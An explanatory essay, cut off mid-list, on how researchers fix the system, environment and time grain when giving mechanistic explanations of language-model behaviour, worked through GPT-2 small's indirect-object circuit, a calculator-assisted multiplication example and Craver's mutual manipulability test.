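# Defining system boundaries and time grain for mechanistic explanation of AI model behaviour

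## What a mechanistic explanation of a model claims, and the three choices behind it

A mechanistic explanation of an AI model's behaviour is an account of which parts of the model produce the behaviour, what each part does and how the parts fit together. Researchers call the search for such accounts mechanistic interpretability, and much of their work concerns language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These networks are trained rather than written line by line. A training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network predicts text well. Someone with full access to the network can read all of those numbers and still not know why it produced one word and not another.

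Before listing any parts, a researcher has to make three choices: what to count as the system, which surroundings to hold fixed while studying it, and what stretch of processing to cover and how finely to divide it into steps. Researchers often make these choices without stating them, and different choices can lead to different lists of parts for what looks like the same behaviour.

### How a language model produces a word

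A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. One run of this computation is called a forward pass. The network is usually a decoder-only transformer, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the standard architecture of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models.

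Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation in the order in which it happens. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice. A set of attention heads, small units that work side by side, add their outputs first. A feed-forward block then adds its own:

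vector after attention = vector before + sum of the heads' outputs

vector after the layer = vector after attention + output of the feed-forward block

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. At the last position, a final matrix converts the total into a score for each vocabulary token, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum, so the gap between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. A gap of 3.56 makes the first token e^3.56, or about 35, times as probable as the second. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split a logit into the amounts that each head and block contributed directly, though a rescaling step before the final matrix complicates this in practice.

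Attention heads are the only part of the network that moves information between positions. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) describes how they do this. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. The match between the query at one position and the key at another sets a weight, the weights sum to one, and the head returns the weighted average of the values. When a head puts a high weight on a position, researchers say that it "attends" to that position. At each position, a head can use information only from that position and earlier ones, while a feed-forward block processes each position independently, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward through the text. For example, the computation at the fifth token in layer 8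 can depend on the computation at the third token in layer 7, but not the reverse.

A model generates longer text by repeating the same steps. It computes probabilities for the next token, a small program called the sampler uses them to pick one, and the model runs again with that token added to the end of the input. The software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Laus and colleagues divide the process into two phases. During prefill, all the prompt's tokens go through the layers in parallel. During decoding, only the newest token does, and its attention heads use the stored keys and values of the earlier tokens. Apart from rounding, the result at each position is the same either way, but the timing differs. The computations for a sentence share one forward pass when a user supplies it, but are spread across separate passes when the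 model writes it.

### The running example

The example throughout is a small behaviour: how GPT-2 small picks a name. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set out to explain it and called the task indirect object identification, or IOI. GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each. It is tiny by present standards, which is a large part of why it was possible to analyse it in this way. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses a version of the task with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the expected next token is "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is the indirect object.

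Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates and a list of 100 English first names. They chose only names, places and objects that are one token long, so that positions line up across sentences. Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the indirect object ("Mary") above the subject ("John") 99.3 per cent of the time. This measure counts a success even if a third word ranks above both. The indirect object's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the subject's, and its mean probability was 49 per cent. IOI is still used as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 per cent accuracy for the model on its own run, which is hard to reconcile with 99.3 unless the prompts or the scoring differ.

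For comparison, Wang and colleagues made a second set of prompts from each template, using three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The grammar is the same and a name still fits the gap, but no name occurs twice, so nothing singles out one name as the answer. Any difference inside the model between the two kinds of prompt has to do with which names occur and which one, if any, repeats.

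A person could solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which include three main groups. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend back to the first, and write into the residual stream a signal that this name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) act at the last token, "for". They read the signal from the second "John" and alter the queries of the third group, the name movers, so that those heads attend less to "John". The name movers also act at "for". They attend to the remaining name, the indirect object, with an average weight of 0.59 and copy it towards the output.

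### What would count as explaining "Mary"

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition from philosophers of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon. In a clock, the gears are the entities, turning is their activity, and the way they mesh is the organisation. In the IOI account, the entities are attention heads at particular token positions, their activities are attending and copying, and the organisation is which head's output reaches which other head, and when. The organisation matters as much as the parts, because a duplicate signal that reached "for" only after the name movers had finished copying would not change which name they copied.

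Some true statements about a model explain nothing in this sense. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn against the re-description fallacy, the belief that saying a model predicts the next token or multiplies matrices settles how it does something. Writing out GPT-2 small as a single formula would describe the model completely, but the formula would apply equally to "Mary", "John" and every other output, so it would not explain why a particular prompt produces a particular name.

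To show that a part of the network matters, a researcher has to change that part, keep the rest as it was and see whether the behaviour changes. Finding information about the answer somewhere inside the network is not enough. Researchers often look for such information by training a second, small classifier to read some property off the model's internal activations, which is called probing. Millière and Buckner compare this to dropping block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. With good enough instruments this may be possible, but the pond does nothing with the word, and a model likewise may not use the information a probe finds.

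Someone who asks "Why does the model say Mary?" may want either of two kinds of explanation. A constitutive explanation describes the parts and activities that make up the behaviour while it happens. A causal-historical explanation describes what led up to the behaviour, namely which training text and training procedure gave GPT-2 small the ability. Wang and colleagues offer both kinds for their finding that some heads copy the name only when researchers disable the usual name movers. They give a constitutive explanation when they report that these backup heads take over and describe what the heads copy. Their causal-historical explanation, which they present as a hypothesis, is that such heads exist because dropout, the practice of switching off random parts of a network during training, rewarded spare capacity. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field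 has so far put most of its effort into constitutive explanations, and sees room for work on how and why mechanisms form during training.

### Circuits, ablation, patching and faithfulness

A constitutive claim usually takes the form of a circuit. Researchers draw the forward pass as a graph, with heads and feed-forward blocks as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that they claim carries out the behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates finding such a subgraph from interpreting it. A researcher can list the 26 heads in a circuit, for example, without saying which ones detect the repeated name and which ones copy the other name.

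Researchers test a circuit by intervening on the model's forward pass. In ablation, they replace an internal activation to remove the information it carries. The replacement value, called the baseline, may be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from another prompt. Wang and colleagues used averages over the prompts with three unrelated names, which keeps the information those prompts share with the IOI prompts and removes the information that differs.

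Activation patching is a form of ablation that replaces an activation with its value from one particular other run. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt and stores the activation of interest, then runs the model on the original prompt with the stored activation substituted in and everything downstream recomputed. The change in the output measures what the patched part contributed. Wang and colleagues did this to the four S-inhibition heads, using activations from sentences in which the two people had traded roles ("When John and Mary went to the store, Mary bought flowers for"). The mean logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so on average the model now ranked "John" above "Mary" by nearly as much as it had ranked "Mary" above "John" before. This result is hard to explain unless those four heads help determine which name the model predicts.

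A test of the whole circuit does the opposite of a test of one part: it ablates everything outside the circuit and asks how much of the behaviour survives. Faithfulness is the name for how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model. For IOI the common measure is the share of the logit difference recovered:

share recovered = (circuit's logit for "Mary" − circuit's logit for "John") ÷ (full model's logit for "Mary" − full model's logit for "John") × 100

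A score of 100 per cent means that the circuit separates the two names as strongly as the full model does. Above 100 per cent it separates them more strongly, and below zero it ranks "John" first. Wang and colleagues report 87 per cent for their circuit, but this score depends a good deal on how one runs the test.

An explanation can score highly without following the same procedure as the model, because two different procedures can produce the same name. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement between outputs behavioural faithfulness. They distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's, layer by layer.

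A circuit also need not contain everything the behaviour depends on. In all their main experiments, Wang and colleagues left the feed-forward blocks running as normal. The model still did well at the task when they knocked out any single block except the first, but it could not do the task at all when they knocked out every block after the first. The blocks may be background conditions, which the behaviour needs but which do not count as part of its mechanism. Or they may be components that nobody had yet described, meaning parts whose activity helps to make up the behaviour. Wang and colleagues left that question for later work.

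### The three choices

Every claim in the IOI account rests on answers to three questions, and it helps to have fixed names for them.

The candidate system is the system that someone proposes as showing the behaviour. It might be one forward pass, a model together with its sampler, or a model inside the larger software that feeds it prompts and runs its tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as giving "model-level" explanations, so their candidate system is the network by itself.

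The environment is everything outside the candidate system that the researcher holds fixed or varies while studying the behaviour. It includes the set of prompts.

The temporal window is the stretch of processing that the explanation covers. The researcher divides this window into steps, and the time grain is the size of those steps, such as a layer, a token or a sentence.

The answer to "why Mary?" changes with each of these choices. If the system is one forward pass over the prompt, the answer is the list of heads above, which explains only the output probabilities. If the system also includes the sampler, the question becomes why the word "Mary" appeared on the screen. The expected name has an average probability of 49 per cent, so a sampler that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities would print it only about half the time, and the draw itself joins the list. For a single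 forward pass, the list also depends on the environment. If every prompt calls for a name, whatever makes the model output a name at all stays constant and drops out of the list, but it returns if some prompts call for a verb or a place. The time window matters because the duplicate-token heads are parts of the mechanism only if the window includes their work at the second "John". If it opens at "for", that work is already stored in the keys and values and counts as history, so only the heads that act at "for" remain. The time grain determines which parts can be separated. With layers as steps, the S-inhibition heads come before the name movers. With token positions as steps, everything that happens at "for" is one step, so the two groups merge into a single item. With one generated token per step, the list has no internal parts, and the explanation covers only the input sentence and the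 output name.

Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. On their view, the best way to divide it into parts depends on the purpose of the research, just as a biologist may study an organ, a cell or a molecule without any of these being the real level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closer to the idea of a single true structure, and argue that a model's learned internal structure contains a unique explanation of how it generalises. But they define that explanation for a given model and a given distribution of inputs, and they test layer by layer whether an explanation matches the model. Their definition therefore already includes the candidate system, the prompts and the time grain, and a researcher who agrees with them still has to specify the first two before looking for the explanation. The list of parts is not arbitrary on either view, because once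 a researcher has fixed one forward pass of GPT-2 small, the IOI prompts and a window that covers the whole sentence, experiments can test whether the S-inhibition heads belong on it.

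## Stating the behaviour and naming the candidate system

Explanations often start from a sentence like "GPT-2 small can identify indirect objects", which is too vague to explain. It doesn't specify whether the right name must be the model's most likely word or the word it actually outputs, which sentences count, or whether the prompt may include solved examples. Each of these choices changes which parts of the model a researcher should look for.

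Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, argues that a claim about a capacity should specify five things: its bearer, time, task family, admissible inputs and resources. Wu's own subject is the capacity to acquire new representations, but the list suits other capacities equally well. For the IOI task it comes out like this:

- The bearer is the system that gets the credit, here GPT-2 small's network.
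- The time is the period in which the bearer has the capacity, here after training, when the weights no longer change.
- The task family is the range of problems, here choosing between two names, one of which occurs twice, in sentences from 15 templates.
- The admissible inputs are the forms in which a problem may arrive, here an unfinished sentence with no instructions and no solved examples.
- The resources are whatever the bearer may draw on while it works, here one forward pass, with no notes and no tools.

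The researcher also has to decide what counts as success, which is not on Wu's list. The full IOI claim is then that, on unfinished sentences from these templates, GPT-2 small with fixed weights gives a higher logit in one forward pass to the name that occurs once than to the name that occurs twice. This wording is clumsy, but it makes clear how to test the claim.

Wu also separates an event, such as GPT-2 small outputting "Mary" once, from a capacity, which is a disposition to succeed across a range of conditions. One success is only some evidence of a capacity. The two can need different explanations, because the model might get one sentence right for a reason peculiar to that sentence, such as "Mary" being a common name, and get the next thousand right for a different reason.

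### How a claim shifts during an argument

GPT-2 small ranks the indirect object above the subject in 99.3 per cent of prompts. Someone who reports that it writes the right name 99.3 per cent of the time has changed the system being described from the network to the network plus its sampler. A sampler that draws at random writes the expected name only about half the time, so the new claim is false for that system even though the original measurement was correct.

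A shift in time is harder to spot. Wu points out that a model inside a training procedure is not interchangeable with the same model after someone has removed it from the procedure. "The model learns from its mistakes" may be true of the first but not of the second, whose weights no longer change. Wu makes the same point about an episode that keeps a memory and one that resets it. For example, an assistant might greet a returning user by name because its software saved a note the day before. An evaluator who clears the notes between sessions won't find this ability. The user and the evaluator could then disagree about whether "the model remembers people" even though they agree on the facts.

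The form of the input also matters. A system might receive a complete rule, examples that follow the rule, or only the chance to investigate. Wu notes that success with one does not guarantee success with another, even if an ideal observer could extract the same information from each. A model that follows the instruction "give the name that occurs only once" may not be able to work out that rule from ten solved sentences. The two tasks probably also need different mechanisms, since one requires the model to read an instruction and the other to compare examples.

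An unnoticed shift in what a test measures can also hide a capacity. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) borrows the distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. A model that has only learned to continue text may fail a test because it can't reply in the required format, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the other options. The tester meant to measure whether the model could solve the problem, but the test also measured whether it could follow the format.

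A shift of this kind produces a misleading score, and a researcher looking for the mechanism can spend months searching inside a network for something that happens elsewhere.

### Candidate systems, from a single head to a group of agents

The smallest candidate system is a part of the network, such as one name-mover head in GPT-2 small. A researcher can treat the rest of the network as the head's environment and ask how the head copies a name. The head alone can explain the copying but not the choice of "Mary", because the S-inhibition heads influence where it attends. In a mixture-of-experts model, the relevant part can also vary from one token to the next, because the model contains alternative blocks of weights and sends each token through only some of them.

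One forward pass is the next step up, and is what most circuit research studies. It can prefer "Mary", but it can't write anything.

The candidate system must include a sampler to put a word on the screen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main distinction is between a model and a language model system, which they define as any software that contains a model and uses it to produce something useful. By this definition, even a model with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, counts as a system. When the sampler runs more than once, there is also a transcript, the growing text that each new forward pass reads.

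A model in its harness is a larger system still. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as a model plus a harness. The harness builds a prompt and calls the model. If the output contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the transcript and calls the model again, until some rule ends the loop. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a survey of agentic AI, also places memory, planners, verifiers, retry logic and the handling of passwords and other credentials in the harness.

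Finally, several such systems may exchange messages, and the group may do things that no member does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a flock of birds or a market, which we may not understand by studying each bird or trader. Van Duijn and colleagues mention Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. Models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once they had explicit steps for reasoning and verification.

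Each candidate system contains the ones before it, so the same object can be in the environment of one candidate and part of a larger one. For example, a calculator is in the environment of a forward pass but can be a component of a model in its harness.

### Multiplying 17 by 24

Suppose a user asks a chatbot "What is 17 times 24?" The answer is 408. The same model could answer in three set-ups: at once, after written steps, or with a calculator. All three share the same time (after training, with fixed weights), inputs (questions in plain words) and task family (products of two two-digit numbers). The 90 two-digit numbers give 8,100 such questions, and a researcher could ask them all. Asking many of them is worthwhile because a model could get 17 × 24 right by having memorised the answer from its training text.

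If the model answers at once and "408" is a single token, it computes the final probabilities in one forward pass, so any multiplying has to happen in the attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The network might recall the product, or one group of components might find the last digit (7 × 4 = 28, so it is 8) while another estimates the size (a bit over 400) and a third combines the two. Only interventions on the network can distinguish these possibilities. If the model splits the answer into the tokens "4", "0" and "8", there are three passes, and the later ones can read the digits already produced, so even an immediate answer may depend on the model's earlier output.

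With written steps, the model might produce "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". No single pass has to multiply 17 by 24. Some passes do easier multiplications, others do an addition, and the transcript carries 340 and 68 from the multiplications to the addition, provided that the model uses what it has written. The sampler matters more here than before, because each draw becomes an input to later passes. If it picks "78" instead of "68" and nothing corrects the error, the sum is 418. If each of the three steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed about 86 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

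When the model uses a calculator, it writes a request such as "multiply(17, 24)". The harness detects the request, runs the calculator and adds the result, 408, to the transcript. The model then copies the number into its reply.

| | Answers at once | Writes out steps | Uses a calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer | Network and sampler | Network, sampler and transcript | Network, sampler, transcript, harness and calculator |
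| Resources | One forward pass, if "408" is one token | One forward pass for each token of the working and the answer | Forward passes for the request and the reply, and one tool call |
| Parts that do the multiplying | Heads and feed-forward blocks, unless the network recalls the product | Heads and feed-forward blocks, in separate passes for 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 | The calculator's code |
| What the other parts do | The sampler picks the answer | The sampler fixes each partial result, and the transcript carries it forward | The network chooses the tool and copies numbers in and out, and the harness runs the call |

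If the chatbot has a calculator, the fact that it gets all 8,100 products right does not show that the model's network contains a multiplication circuit. The whole system, including the calculator, gets the products right, and saying that the chatbot "is this model" substitutes the network for that system.

Worse, a researcher who looks for the multiplication circuit will find what seems to be evidence of it. Ablating the heads that copy "17" into the request will make the final answer wrong, although those heads never multiplied anything. A better test is to make the calculator return 409. If the chatbot then prints 409, it was relying on the calculator. If it still prints 408, the network has also worked out or remembered the product. A researcher can just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model can't multiply because it fails when it answers at once. That conclusion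 doesn't explain how the same weights succeed with written steps.

One could also list the calculator as a resource and keep the network and sampler as the bearer. "The model answers correctly when it has a calculator" is still a true claim. But the statement has to include the calculator somewhere, or the reader will think the network did the calculation.

### Model-level and system-level explanation

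Ayonrinde and Jaburi would count only part of this table as within the scope of mechanistic interpretability. In their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they ask that explanations focus on the neural network and "not the sampling method or other system-level properties". On this view, the research aims to explain the probability distribution the network outputs and nothing after it.

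The best reason for this restriction is practical. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a researcher can observe a network exactly, intervene on it at any point and reproduce every experiment perfectly. Few sciences allow this much control, and researchers lose much of it once the candidate system includes random draws, a web search or a user who may reply differently tomorrow. The network is also the part that most needs explaining, because nobody wrote the procedure it learned, whereas the sampler and the harness run on code that people wrote and can read.

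A model-level explanation can show why "408" gets a high probability when the model answers at once, or why the network writes a calculator request instead of a guess. It can't show where the 408 comes from in the calculator case, because the network doesn't compute the product. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede the general point, writing "Though models may think, only systems behave", and expect trouble wherever the relation between model and system is complicated. A feature in the network may be only a pointer to a process elsewhere in the system. For instance, an activation might mark where the calculator's result goes without containing the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the field's focus on models as a historical accident and see an opening for a new field that studies systems.

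Those who want that new field point out that nobody ever measures a bare model. To get a score, a tester has to choose a prompt and a way of turning probabilities into answers, and developers choose ones that work well. On this view, mathematical ability belongs to a particular system, and the three columns of the table describe three systems with different abilities. The study of human cognition gives this view some support. Van Duijn and colleagues cite the extended mind thesis, on which a notebook that someone reliably consults counts as part of that person's cognitive process. They compare the context window (the text a model can read at one time) to working memory, the weights to long-term knowledge, and a harness's added storage to the notebook.

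System-level explanation works well for sequences of actions. If a coding agent runs the same test three times, the cause may be a retry rule in the harness, which an engineer can find by reading the code and the log but not by studying attention heads. The log also shows which test the model asked for, but not why it chose that test over another. The model's written reasoning may help explain the choice, provided the reasoning influenced it. Otherwise, someone has to examine the network's internals.

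There is also very little properly mechanistic work at the system level. Van Duijn and colleagues tabulate the evidence on five topics, from linguistic understanding to consciousness, separating behavioural tests from research on what models represent and on which representations they causally use. They list at least a little causal research on every topic for models on their own, but none for agentic systems. This is partly because such experiments need the model's weights, which researchers outside the large developers mostly have only for smaller models.

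Zhu and Cai draw the boundary wider still. They argue that the relevant unit for any reported result is

S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the system operates, and U the user or institution that sets the objective and gives permission to act. People whom the actions merely affect stay outside. Their "environment" is part of the unit, unlike the environment in the sense used so far.

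Their best reason is that changing any of the four can change the result. A different set of commands can alter what an agent achieves with the same weights, and the same file deletion is a success if the user asked for it and a breach if not. An explanation that leaves out U can describe the deletion but can't explain why it was a breach. Zhu and Cai are mainly concerned with when it is safe to delegate work to a machine, and four items are not too many for that purpose. S works less well as a boundary for a mechanism, because it lists everything that might matter without separating components from background conditions. It is also laborious to test, since even two versions of each item give 16 systems to compare.

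The written statement of the behaviour should settle most of this disagreement. If the behaviour is a probability, a single forward pass is enough to explain it, and including a sampler would only add noise. If the behaviour is something an agent did over twenty steps, a circuit within one forward pass can explain at most one of those steps. Such cases need a system-level account that identifies the step that decided the outcome and includes a model-level account of that step. Van Duijn and colleagues' evidence suggests that the field has barely begun to produce such combined accounts.

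### The character and the thread as bearers

People usually attribute a capacity to "Claude" or to a companion they have named themselves, and rarely to a forward pass or a harness. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, use the term "character" for an entity that a language model simulates or role-plays and that at least appears to have a stable psychology. They take the notion from work by Shanahan and colleagues.

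Something inside the network corresponds to the character. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model can infer and represent properties of the agent likely to have produced a text, and that these representations influence what it generates next. An interpretability researcher can look for them with the usual tools. But "the network represents a helpful speaker" describes the network, while "the character is helpful" describes the character, so evidence for the first claim doesn't automatically support the second. Claims about the character are also hard to drop. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that if the words in a conversation are not the model's own, it is unclear whose they are, since many of the more striking phrases did not turn up in a web search.

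In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers asks what users are talking to and settles on virtual entities tied to "conversation-based memory threads". A thread is a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation history of the one before. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, sets out the alternatives that Chalmers rejects. Chalmers rejects the model itself because weights are only numbers until some hardware runs them. He rejects a particular piece of hardware because it serves many users and a conversation can move between machines. He also rejects a virtual instance, meaning one running copy of the model spread over several machines, because a provider can switch models in mid-conversation without seeming to replace the interlocutor.

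Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, denies that anything persists through the conversation. Keeling and Street quote him as saying that each step is a separate processing event, and that ten exchanges may run in ten data centres, connected only by a textual record. He compares this to a patient who sees a different doctor at every visit, since having full notes does not make the new doctor the same person as the old one.

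*Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* replies that the comparison leaves out the weights. To match the chatbot case, the second doctor would need the same brain state and history of experience as the first, and then it is less obvious that they differ in any way that matters. Birch also argues that the internal state at one step largely leaves the next one open, because the sampler picks a token in between. The paper replies that someone who writes down five possible actions with probabilities, lets a random device choose one and carries it out has not become a different person. The reply helps mechanistic explanation on a narrower point. A move from Vancouver to Texas need not change the computation, because another machine with the same weights can rebuild the stored keys and values from the text, apart from rounding. A change of model does change the computation, even if the user notices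 nothing.

Keeling and Street think Birch looks for the character in the wrong place. They locate it in the conversation, where the user and the model each predict the other, and not inside any model. They rely on Daniel Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if describing it is more efficient than recording every physical detail. On this view, the character has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts the conversation efficiently and accurately. Keeling and Street don't defend this theory of mind, and argue only that their view is plausible if the theory is right. They also accept that Dungeons and Dragons characters have no minds of their own, because the players' minds explain the game more simply. A sceptic will want to treat chatbots the same way, with the model as the player, but Keeling and Street reject that reading.

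If the user helps to make up the character, the user belongs in the candidate system, and experiments on the network alone could not identify all of the character's parts. A thread is easier to study because a researcher can change its parts (the weights, the history and the sampler's draws) one at a time.

Congdon objects that even the thread may be too neat a unit. A single instruction to play a villain can reverse what a chatbot appears to believe, and it is hard to say whether the user is then talking to someone new. A provider could also, in principle, change models at every token, and Congdon suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist token by token. But on the definition he quotes from Chalmers, a thread need not end when the model changes, because only the history has to pass from one step to the next. A useful experiment would be to switch models while the chatbot is playing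 the villain. If the character survives, the transcript is enough to sustain it in either model; if it disappears, the first model's weights were contributing something that the second model lacks. Congdon expects that a conversation alternating between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet would stay coherent, but he has not tried it.

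## Testing whether a part belongs to the mechanism

Once a researcher has stated the behaviour and named the candidate system, ablation gives a first list of parts whose removal damages the behaviour. This list is usually too long. Mental arithmetic requires a heartbeat, and a transformer needs the steps that rescale its vectors in order to pick a name, but neither explains why one answer comes out instead of another. Both look like background conditions. To separate these from components, philosophers of science have proposed adding an experiment in the opposite direction, in which the researcher starts or stops the behaviour and checks whether the part responds.

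### Craver's two-way test

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed this test in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* and called it mutual manipulability. It applies to a system S that does something, written ψ, and a smaller thing X that does something else, written φ. For example, the roundworm C. elegans backs away when something touches its head. The worm is S, backing away is ψ, a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML is X, and the neuron's firing is φ. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate the account as three conditions that together suffice to show that X's activity belongs to the mechanism:

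- Parthood: X is part of S.
- Bottom-up: some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
- Top-down: some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

The two changes must occur under the conditions being asked about. If someone asks how a healthy worm backs away, changes that occur only in a frozen worm don't meet this requirement.

Biologists can test the bottom-up condition by destroying the neuron and tapping the worm, or by stimulating the neuron with a current and seeing whether the worm retreats without a tap. They test the top-down condition by tapping the worm and recording from the neuron.

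On Craver's stated rule, a part that meets both manipulation conditions is a component, a part that meets neither is irrelevant, and a mixed result leaves the question open. In practice he was stricter and treated a single failure as enough to exclude a part. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote his example of the extra blood flow that brain scanners detect while someone performs a task. The blood flow responds to the task, but Craver excludes it because preventing the increase would not stop the person from performing the task.

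In 2012 David Kaplan proposed using the same test to find where a system ends. Philosophers had been arguing about whether thinking can extend beyond the brain, and each side defined thinking in a way the other rejected. Krickel explains in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion* that Kaplan's idea was attractive because one can take a behaviour that everyone agrees involves thinking, use the test to find its components and see where they are, without defining thinking.

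Kaplan's example was a 1995 study by Ballard and colleagues, in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. Baumgartner and Wilutzky describe the results in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?* If people memorised a block's colour and position together, they would look from the pattern to the supply of blocks only once per block. For most blocks they did so at least twice, presumably because they checked the colour and the position separately. Giving people the task changed their eye movements, and making them stare at the centre of the screen made them slower and less accurate. Kaplan concluded that the eye movements are components of the memory behaviour. Changing gravity would also affect the copying, but gravity is not a component because the copying can't affect it.

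### The same test on a language model

For a language model, whether a component meets the parthood condition depends on the candidate system. For example, an attention head is inside a forward pass, but a calculator is not.

The bottom-up test is an ablation. In the IOI task, the researcher ablates a head and measures how much the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" shrinks. A stimulation test would patch the head's activation from a sentence with a repeated name into a sentence with three different names, to see whether the model ranks one of the names lower.

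In the top-down test, the researcher turns the task on and off through the prompt and records what the head does. The usual IOI sentences turn it on, and the comparison sentences with three unrelated names turn it off. The researcher should also check the output of each run, because the behaviour has not occurred if the model ranks "John" above "Mary".

The table gives invented figures for three parts. For the heads, "activity" is the attention weight from "for" to the name in the second clause. The normalisation step rescales each vector to a standard size before the next block uses it. Its activity is the size of that correction relative to the model's average. The intact model's logit difference is 3.5.

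| Part | Activity with task on | Activity with task off | Logit difference after ablation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.4 | Passes both tests |
| Normalisation step | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.0 | Passes bottom-up only |
| Head B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 3.5 | Passes top-down only |

Head A is a component by Craver's test. Head B is like the blood flow in the brain scanner, since it responds to the repeated name but the model does equally well without it. A researcher who looked only at attention weights would have picked Head B over Head A. Millière and Buckner warn against relying on attention weights alone, because they provide little evidence of how information flows through the network.

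The model needs the normalisation step, but the step does much the same thing whether or not a name repeats, so it looks like a background condition, as gravity did for Kaplan. But this result depends on what counts as turning the task off. If the researcher used strings of random characters instead of sentences with three names, the correction might well change, and the step would then pass both tests. Krickel cites a similar case from Craver's book. Completing word stems, such as turning "mot" into "motor", requires a beating heart, and a sufficiently torturous version of the task would affect the heartbeat, so the heart would pass too.

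Hewitson, Kaplan and Sutton suggested in 2018 also asking how precisely a part can steer the behaviour. As Krickel explains, stopping the heart ends the word task, but no change to the heartbeat makes the person choose one word over another. In a model, changing the correction just before the final matrix strengthens or weakens all of the model's preferences together. By contrast, patching the S-inhibition heads made GPT-2 small prefer "John" to "Mary".

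The top-down test could also help answer the question Wang and colleagues left open about the feed-forward blocks. They found that the model fails at IOI without the later blocks, but this is only the bottom-up half of the evidence. A researcher could record the blocks' outputs on both sets of sentences. If the outputs don't differ in any way that affects the choice of name, the blocks are background conditions for this behaviour. If they do differ, patching in only the difference would show whether the blocks contribute to the choice.

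### Changing the whole also changes its parts

Craver took his idea of an experiment from James Woodward's theory of causation, in which X counts as a cause of Y only if an experimenter can change Y by changing X, without affecting Y in any other way. For example, someone testing whether a thermostat controls a room's temperature should turn the dial without also lighting a fire.

Baumgartner and Gebharter argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that no top-down experiment can satisfy this requirement. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Its cells release potassium ions, the pressure inside them drops, and the tissue collapses. The folding can't change unless at least one of these processes changes. A touch therefore affects the folding and the cells by separate routes, rather than affecting the cells through the folding.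 Philosophers call this a fat-handed intervention. If the top-down condition requires an intervention that isn't fat-handed, nothing can meet it and no mechanism has any components. The alternative is to say that a whole and its parts cause each other, which most philosophers in this field reject.

Baumgartner and Gebharter treat this problem as evidence. If every known way of changing the folding also changes the ions, the pressure or the tissue, the best explanation may be that the folding consists of those processes. This pattern does not prove that it does, because separate effects of a common cause can also change together.

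Craver and colleagues answer in their 2021 revision that experimenters don't need to intervene on the whole, as the objection assumes they do. Someone who taps a worm acts on the start of a process, records a neuron in the middle and watches for the retreat at the end. On the revised view, a component is something that lies causally between the input and the output. Harinen had already developed a similar account in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014). The revised view fits language models well because a researcher changes the prompt, records a head and reads the logits, and never has to intervene on "identifying the indirect object" as a whole.

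The revised test has four requirements:

- Silencing: when the input is present, silencing the part changes or prevents the output.
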